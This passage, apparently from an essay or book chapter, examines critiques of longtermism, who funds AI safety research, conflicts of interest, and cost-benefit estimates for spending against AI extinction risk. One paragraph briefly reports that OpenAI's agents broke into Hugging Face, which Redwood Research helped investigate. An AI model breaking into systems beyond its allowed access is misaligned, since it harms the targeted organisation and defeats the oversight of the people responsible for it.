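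They argue that the old attitudes have survived along with the old aim. Jaiswal notes that they quote statements from leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Crary cites an anti-Black email that Bostrom wrote in the mid-1990s. He apologised for it in 2023, in terms she also considers racist. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity will become less intelligent because intelligent people have fewer children. He thought other developments would make the question irrelevant long before that could happen.

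Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and researchers use methods partly derived from his work to study racial bias in software. Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and his enthusiasm for eugenics is no reason to think that protecting wildlife is wrong.

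The history matters if a present-day view still contains what was objectionable about eugenics. Eugenicists ranked people by their supposed worth, and officials in many countries sterilised people by force. Beckstead's argument that saving a life in a rich country has greater value for the future comes uncomfortably close to such a ranking, although he has since denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable. But someone who takes a drug to improve her own memory neither ranks nor coerces anyone, and MacAskill's definition of longtermism doesn't mention human enhancement. A critic therefore has to find the ranking or the coercion in what longtermists now believe, and she can then object to it directly, without the history.

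Quotations are also limited evidence of what a whole community thinks. They can show that particular leaders held racist views, which matters when those leaders shape a field. But only a comparison between groups could show that such views are more common among effective altruists or AI researchers than among other people of similar age and education.

Origins also matter when a belief depends on trusting someone's judgement. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the risk from AI is large or small, and then hears an expert say that it is large. If such experts say this 90 percent of the time when the risk is large and 30 percent of the time when it is small, she should raise her estimate from 50 to 75 percent. She then learns that the expert's institute hires only people who already believe the risk is large, so he was just as likely to say this if the risk was small. His opinion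 is therefore no evidence either way, and her estimate should return to 50 percent. It should not fall further, because she has learned nothing that suggests the risk is small.

This applies to the many estimates of the chance of catastrophe that rest on personal judgement, including Ord's one-in-five chance that humanity would lose control of its future. It has little bearing on Parfit's arguments about future people, which readers can assess for themselves.

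The same standard applies to the critics. Buchanan and Levinson ask how someone living in a society full of distorted beliefs can know that her own criticism isn't distorted. They suggest learning from people in the past who managed it, such as the first British abolitionists. Torres's years as a transhumanist may have left a grudge, or may have given Torres a better understanding of the movement than outsiders have, but neither would show whether Torres's arguments are sound.

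### The critics' own values

Critics who put present harms first also have ideals. Crary wants a "just and livable future" and thinks movements against racism and environmental destruction have long worked towards one. Torres has called for humility, closeness to nature and lower birth rates, and has proposed that humanity slow or completely halt technological innovation.

Brennan asks what people would lose as a result. For most of history, only half of children lived to 15, and now 96 percent do. Premature babies and many disabled people depend on technology to survive, and nobody has found a lasting way out of poverty without economic growth. Brennan acknowledges that Torres may have exaggerated, but concludes that the two sides disagree only about what utopia should look like.

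That conclusion goes too far, because Torres also objects to what people may do for the sake of a utopia. But Brennan is right that putting present harms first requires a moral judgement, as does putting distant harms first. Some of the disagreement is also factual. Even Ord's low estimate of the risk from climate change would by itself give a longtermist reason to consider drastic measures, such as the temporary ban on aeroplanes that Brennan suggests. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more dangerous. If they changed their minds about that, they could prioritise climate change without changing their moral views.

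People with opposed values can also support similar policies. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AI race would leave our species marginalised and eventually eliminated. Yudkowsky, unlike Torres, would welcome a posthuman future if people could reach it safely.

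### Doctrine, movement and institutions

The doctrine of longtermism is too limited to be an ideology even in the neutral sense. Someone who accepts that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority could be a socialist or a libertarian, and could want governments to ban AGI or subsidise it. Proponents have published arguments for the doctrine, and neither its popularity with billionaires nor its links to transhumanism can refute them.

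The movement does have an ideology in the neutral sense. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that ideologies include the concepts people absorb as well as the beliefs they state. A student who learns to divide disasters into existential ones and all others may come to see a famine as a lesser disaster before she has examined the reasons for the division. Crary's functional criticism has some force, because such habits can draw attention away from present injustice. But the movement's habits vary. Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders support both causes that help people now and causes that mainly affect the future.

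The best-supported form of the charge is the functional criticism of AI companies that gain trust and influence by warning about a technology they are racing to build. Someone can accept this criticism and still accept every premise of longtermism. Whether a similar criticism applies to foundations that fund existential risk research depends on whether their money has changed what researchers study and feel free to say.

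## Longtermist funders and existential-risk researchers

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the research on extinction risk from AI. Some of them also invested early in AI companies, and their advisers have lived with, married or worked for those companies' leaders. Critics infer that researchers tell these donors what they want to hear. The payments are fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to establish whether they affect what researchers conclude.

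### The grant-makers

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it changed its name, it reported having given more than $4 billion to all causes since its founding (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

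Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the last $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is initially its only funder, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

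Nobody publishes a full account of who pays for the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives these estimates for four funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

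On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 82 percent of the four funders' money in 2025 and would provide 59 percent in 2026. Both shares are rough, because the bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own and some money may appear in two rows. The table also leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams.

It also leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives away much of his money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organisations recommended in that year's round of about $34 million and found that 86 percent of the money went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. The fund asks a handful of outside "recommenders" to judge the applications. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has done this three times, warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had no time to investigate all the promising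 applicants seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb.

Some researchers have other funders. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had more than £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers.

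Coefficient Giving funds global health as well as longtermist work. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that its largest grant ever was for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It provided $212 million of the $276 million, and GiveWell provided the rest. It also raised its 2026 budget for charities that GiveWell recommends to $1 billion, about as much as it planned to spend on AI safety, though it called this a one-off surge. A critic who says that worry about AI has driven out concern for the poor has to explain why the field's main funder gives so much to both.

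### The FTX Future Fund

For nine months in 2022, Bankman-Fried was on course to rival Open Philanthropy. His Future Fund opened that February, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead ran the foundation behind it, Aschenbrenner worked there and MacAskill advised it. All three had written influential longtermist arguments, and they were also helping decide who got paid to work on them.

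The FTX Future Fund's entire team resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX was collapsing, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some organisations had already hired people because they expected the money. Others had to worry about grants they had already spent, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover its gifts. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that clawbacks followed.

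The collapse of FTX showed how quickly a field with few donors can lose much of its income. It had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Bankman-Fried also funded work to prevent pandemics, and his fraud does not change how dangerous they are either.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes the grant as the start of a partnership in which Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A few months later, Open Philanthropy generally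 stopped publishing such disclosures and kept them internal.

Some effective altruists now regret the grant because they think it sped up the race. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on their forum, one participant who had gone over the history with Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have got started without the money. It would probably have had to look for its next investors sooner. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 before its money ran out. Nobody can answer that now. Either way, people who feared AI helped pay for its development in the hope of influencing it from inside.

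The ties to Anthropic are closer. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the following year. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who founded the company with her brother Dario and others, and he now works there. Transformer reports that another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a post in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist, and that Dario Amodei has signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

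Dario Amodei says he isn't part of the movement, according to The Standard (2026), and Scribner notes that neither he nor his sister has identified as an effective altruist. Torres dismisses this and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". The label doesn't establish much, since an effective altruist need not be a longtermist, and 30 people are a small part of a workforce of thousands. But the friendships, marriages and investments exist whatever the Amodeis call themselves, and readers need to know about them when someone from one of these organisations vouches for another.

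Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to reduce the conflict. They own no part of OpenAI. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna says in Forbes India's *Change agents*. The shares were worth an estimated $500 million that November. Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer get richer from them, but they still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because they would have more to give to causes they care about. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a further step, a promise to spend future equity from such investments on bednets.

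Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, more than any other company had ever raised in a stock market debut. Its seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, together hold about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If they keep their promise and the price holds, they will give away about $120 billion, nearly 30 times what Coefficient Giving had directed to all causes by the time it changed its name. They haven't said how much of the money will go to AI safety.

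### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI policy staff in Congress, the Defense Department, the State Department and influential think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits and places fellows with technical knowledge. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Two months later, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

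Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards speculative ones. They also feared that licences for advanced AI, which some in the network favoured, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Politico established that the fellows were there and who paid them, but did not show that any of them had altered a bill because of a funder's wishes. Horizon, rather than Open Philanthropy, picks the fellows, and the offices that host them decide what they do. A funder could still influence policy without giving orders, by making sure that the only AI specialist in a senator's office was someone who already worried about extinction.

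Technology companies were funding a similar arrangement. In December 2023 Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has since attacked groups with ties to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". There is a good objection to private donors paying for public officials' advisers, and it applies to both programmes.

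### Choosing topics and people

Funding can skew a field's body of evidence even if every paper is honest. Suppose funders support 90 researchers who look for ways AI systems could deceive people and ten who look for reasons to expect good behaviour, and each finds one true result. A reader who counts results will conclude that the evidence for danger is nine times as strong, although the ratio reflects only how many researchers worked on each question.

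Direct evidence shows that funders influence the choice of research topics. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says that a call for proposals on several priority research directions helped raise the organisation's spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The organisation has since started *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Berger recognises the danger and warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a grant-maker thinks it has all the answers and treats its grantees almost like subcontractors.

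All funders, including governments, steer research to some degree, and it makes sense for a donor who worries about AI to fund work on it. The harm from this steering depends on what researchers would otherwise have studied. Cremer and Kemp showed how far Bostrom's papers dominate the field, but they did not show that funding caused this. Someone could test whether it did by comparing the topics researchers chose before and after they received a grant.

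Donors can also influence who enters the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by Stanford students to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project grew into MATS, a training programme that accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. MATS reports that over 80 percent of its former fellows now work full-time in AI safety and security. Some hold safety jobs at the largest AI companies and in government institutes. Berger mentions that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

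People who don't worry about AI seldom apply to a programme like this, so agreement among AI safety researchers that the risk is serious is very weak evidence that it is. The same selection occurs in most fields that study a danger, such as climate science and epidemiology. It becomes a problem when nobody outside the field checks the results, and Navaie's small sample of alignment papers is some evidence that outside checks are rare.

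### Deference to funders

When one organisation provides most of the money, a few people's judgement carries great weight. Coefficient Giving recently reduced the number of approvals it requires, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Requiring fewer approvals speeds up decisions, which helps if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years. It also leaves less time for anyone to object, and makes researchers who want money more likely to try to find out what one grant-maker believes.

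Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, describes how such deference might operate unnoticed. Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for nearly 20 years, thinks they are good at expressing uncertainty inside a model, for instance by moving from 80 to 60 percent confidence, but much worse at doubting the model itself. He says they seldom ask which futures matter or who is entitled to set the priorities. Because the movement also steers careers and capital, he argues, its blind spots affect everyone. His description is plausible, but he bases it mainly on long acquaintance and doesn't compare rationalists with other groups of experts.

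Funders have sometimes paid people to disagree with them. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its staff's views about AI. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy held a similar contest and awarded $225,000. The winners included Bates, who argued that the risk was probably lower than most estimates, and a group of economists who argued from financial market prices that investors did not expect transformative AI any time soon. Berger spent most of his time at Open Philanthropy working on global health, and says he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important as his colleagues thought.

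These contests count against the idea that donors reward only agreement. But they invited people to dispute a forecast, so someone who argued that Open Philanthropy had too much power over the field could not expect a prize.

### Dependence and the fear of criticising

Cremer and Kemp made that kind of argument in *Democratising Risk*, and Cremer described the reaction in a forum post in December 2021. She wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that they might lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised the central figures of effective altruism. Some people tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending donors, while others encouraged them. Cremer said that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the disputes.

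Cremer said that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified. Her post is good evidence that people in the field were afraid, but no evidence that a funder had ever punished a critic. It is also one side's account of private conversations. Her account gained some support in January 2023, when about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a long criticism of the movement, and stayed anonymous, citing the risk to their careers and chances of future funding.

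Even groundless fear can do damage if it keeps researchers quiet. If ten researchers have the same objection and nine of them say nothing, the field will seem close to agreement. The published record can't show how common this is, because it doesn't include the papers people decided not to write. An anonymous survey could, especially if it compared researchers with permanent university posts to those whose salaries depend on the next grant.

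Open criticism is possible, since Thorstad and others wrote theirs at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. However, philosophers with university careers ahead of them may have felt safer than the staff of a small non-profit, and these philosophers criticized arguments rather than donors.

The staff of a non-profit with one funder have the most to lose. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later, as FAR.AI, another safety research group, already does. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. An organisation with three or four donors can risk annoying one of them, unless they all talk to each other and share the same view. Many technical researchers can also work elsewhere. Berger complains that the people he wants to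 hire could earn millions of dollars a year on the safety teams of the large AI companies. Those jobs would free them from the foundations but make them dependent on an employer with far more at stake.

Anthropic's new wealth raises the same worry more sharply. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might one day review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who owns no shares could still hope for gifts from people who do. A forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that these donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

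Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more advanced AI, goes further. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her evidence is that it didn't fund her, but it might equally have refused because its staff thought her campaign wouldn't work. To find out, someone would have to compare how Coefficient Giving treats applicants who differ in how much they would hurt Anthropic but are otherwise similar. Transformer printed her accusation while disclosing that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, so at least one grantee was willing to publish something its funder would not have liked.

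### What a conflict of interest shows

Money can bias research. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturers with studies that were not. The sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often. Doctors still use them, but they read the methods, look for missing results and give more weight to trials that someone else has repeated.

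The more a conflict of interest biases experts, the less we should trust them. The expert in the earlier example calls the risk from AI large 90 percent of the time if it is and 30 percent of the time if it isn't, so their word should raise an undecided reader's confidence that the risk is large from 50 to 75 percent. Suppose funding leads a quarter of the experts who would have called the risk small to call it large instead. Experts would then call it large 92.5 percent of the time if it is and 47.5 percent of the time if it isn't, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 66 percent. Their testimony would still be evidence unless the bias made them say the same thing whether or not the risk was large.

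Arguments and observations don't depend on trust in the same way. Redwood helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, on which it relies, gets most of its money from a couple who have held shares in one of OpenAI's rivals. That is a good reason to check Redwood's interpretation against the accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not to doubt that the break-in happened. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before anyone at Redwood looked into it, and OpenAI itself published a report on what its agents had done.

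Critics should also ask which views the funding encourages. Someone who owns part of an AI company gains if people believe that AI is powerful and loses if governments ban it. A safety researcher gains if the danger looks serious but solvable, since nobody pays for work on a trivial or hopeless problem. These interests favour the view that the risk is serious, that research can reduce it, and that the best approach is to work with the companies. They give neither person a reason to persuade the public that disaster is certain. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. He may be right, but one would expect someone in his position to say this, and longtermists should scrutinise it more than they usually do. On this view, the donors' influence may have made the field too friendly to AI companies, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

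### Concern outside the network

People feared AI before longtermist money existed, which suggests that the money is not the only source of the fear. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Both had died by 1964, decades before Bostrom wrote about existential risk.

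Hinton spent ten years at Google and had strong financial reasons to be optimistic about AI. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, was an established professor in Montreal when he began to warn about extinction in 2023. Bengio has since become less independent, because LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025 to design safer AI, took money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, among others. But he changed his mind about AI before he accepted the money. Both men had heard arguments that longtermists such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped to spread, and Gebru objects to Bengio for this reason. But hearing an argument from someone is different from being paid to believe it, and both men were better placed than most people to see its flaws.

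Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the existential danger from AI is greatly exaggerated, and he worked for Meta for most of the years in which he said so. A reader who discounts Open Philanthropy's grantees because of who pays them should discount LeCun for the same reason, and will then have to look at the arguments on both sides.

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts in late 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, the median respondent gave a 5 or 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely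 than bad ones.

This survey has some connection to the network, because AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, but most of its respondents had no such ties. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation would have given extinction a 10 percent chance, the respondents who did would still make up 6 to 8 percent of all invited researchers, or more than a thousand people. In a separate 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, by Julian Michael and colleagues, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

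Such surveys make it hard to argue that only people funded by longtermists worry about the risk, though they can't establish how large it is, as Cremer and Kemp objected.

### The money on the other side

Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 is a large sum for a charity but small compared with the AI industry's finances. According to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $16.96 billion, or $1 billion every five or six days. It spent roughly $14 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first nine months of the year. Alongside its stock market listing, it raised $26 billion more from technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. All of these firms benefit if customers and governments think AI is safe enough to use.

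Commercial money also goes into politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. These larger commercial interests don't excuse hidden interests on the other side, but anyone who consistently judges claims about AI by who funds them will distrust reassurance at least as much as alarm.

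The two kinds of money are also merging. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and said the gift would not influence which projects the organisers chose, according to *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (Business Today). Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much those companies are worth.

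On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Researchers who depend on donations from its shareholders will come under pressure too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. Much of the money for safety research would disappear at the same time. One commenter on a draft of his questions thought that might be tolerable, because the research would be less urgent if AI had stalled.

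## Whether AI safety work needs longtermism

Longtermists pay for much AI safety research, but the research may be worth doing even if longtermism is false, because an AI that killed everyone in 2040 would kill most of the people alive today.

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that effective altruists made the case for reducing existential risk harder to accept, because they often began by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as about themselves. Yet a forecast by Ajeya Cotra gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI, or AI that profoundly changes the world, by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, so anyone under about 50 had reason to fear for their own life. Alexander thought that longtermists and people who plan carefully for the next hundred years would rarely disagree about what to do. The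 Slow Boring newsletter essay *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise says that curbing existential risk is important "even without big philosophy ideas".

This argument still requires AI to be dangerous. If Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that AI agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, giving up longtermism does not answer his objection. Its defenders also have to show that money spent on AI safety does enough good for people alive today.

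### The cost of each life saved

Suppose that spending $1 billion lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. The US Department of Transportation valued a life saved at $11.8 million in 2021 when it judged safety measures, so by its standard the spending would be well worth the money. If the US government counted only Americans, it would save 330 lives in expectation at about $3 million each, still well below $11.8 million.

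The best health charities are much cheaper. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $4,000, and Alexander's figures imply about $4,300. GiveWell expects $2.6 billion to save 340,000 lives, or about $7,600 each. If a life costs $5,000 to save, charities can save 200,000 lives with $1 billion. To match that, the same amount of AI safety spending would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000, 25 times the cut in the example. The break-even point is 1 in 32,000 at $4,000 a life and about 1 in 61,000 at $7,600.

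Whether $1 billion can do that depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the money would remove. The table gives the cost per life saved for four estimates of the risk, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

| Risk of extinction by AI | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 3% (experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament) | $420 | $4,200 | $42,000 |
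| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3,300 | $33,000 | $330,000 |
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill's minimum) | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |

Every figure is far below $11.8 million, but only five of the twelve are below $5,000. The case for more government spending therefore holds even at low estimates of the risk, while the case for a donor to choose AI safety over bednets often does not. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions (a 0.1 percent risk, of which 1 percent is removed), AI safety costs $12,500 per life saved and does less than half as much good per dollar as bednets for people now alive.

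Nobody has measured what share of the risk $1 billion would remove. Each additional billion would probably remove less, because researchers and funders take up the most promising projects first. Alexander thought that even $30 million could reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to spend about $1 billion on AI safety in a year, so a donor's decision depends on how much risk the next billion would remove.

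Two corrections favour the charities. A child saved from malaria may live another 60 years, while the average person now alive has about 40 left. If we count years of life instead of lives, the break-even cut rises by half, to about 1 in 27,000. And if an AI catastrophe came in 2090, most of the people in the calculation would already have died of other causes. A third correction favours AI safety spending, because the calculation leaves out AI disasters that would kill millions of people without killing everyone, and the same spending might prevent some of them.

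### What governments should spend

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of the risk from AI (10 percent), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and full-scale nuclear war (5 percent) into a total risk of 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over ten years. On these figures, an average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

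They propose a ten-year programme that includes new vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for dangerous pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
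2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, a discount of 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

Americans alive today would receive about 80 percent of the years of life saved. That share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test without counting anyone not yet born. On assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

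The result depends on the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit our evidence, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With the cautious values above, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. That seems modest if the risk is 1.85 percent a decade, but if the risk were 1 percent a century, or about 0.1 percent a decade, the programme would have to remove more than half of it. A reader who thinks Ord's estimates are far too high can therefore reject the conclusion whether or not they accept longtermism.

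AI is also only a small part of the programme. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Nearly all the rest goes on preventing pandemics, which experience also supports. Economists estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. No past AI disaster provides a comparable figure. Still, the AI work is cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test on its own. On the same cautious values, $10 billion would be well spent if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

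The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its national income in lost economic activity to address a Covid-19 mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on AI risk (roughly $300 billion for the United States) is justified in most of the scenarios he models, even if future generations are given no weight. He includes misuse as well as loss of control, and Gilson (2026) reports that one of Jones's two worst cases is an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands. As with Shulman and Thornley's programme, the result assumes that the money would reduce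 the risk.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that democratic governments should not adopt strong longtermism, because it would burden people now alive too heavily. A government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never left, and voters would remove it from office. They think strong longtermism would also add little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and many measures overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1 percent. Halving the chance of an outbreak removes half a percentage point, but then halving the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe removes only another quarter.

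Those numbers are invented, and the claim that ordinary policy would be almost as safe needs better evidence than an illustration. Many people also hold views between the two policies. They think human extinction would be especially bad, but not that preventing it outweighs everything else. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they described a future much better than the present.

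Shulman and Thornley make room for such views by also counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which are well-equipped shelters whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. This seems a fair way for longtermists to influence a democracy, because they have to persuade citizens before they can spend public money.

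### Where longtermism changes the answer

Longtermism matters most for projects with a very small chance of success. If $1 billion cuts extinction risk by only one in 100 million, it saves 80 people now alive in expectation, at $12.5 million each, and fails even the US government's test. If we count 10¹⁴ future lives, the same project saves a million lives in expectation at $1,000 each, which is less than bednets cost per life saved.

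A donor's choice between AI safety and the best health charities depends on longtermism if $1 billion would cut the risk by less than 1 in 40,000 but more than 1 in 500 million. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is inside that range. Tarsney's much more cautious figure, which comes to 1 in 50 billion, is so low that the health charities would be the better choice even if the donor counted 10¹⁴ future lives.

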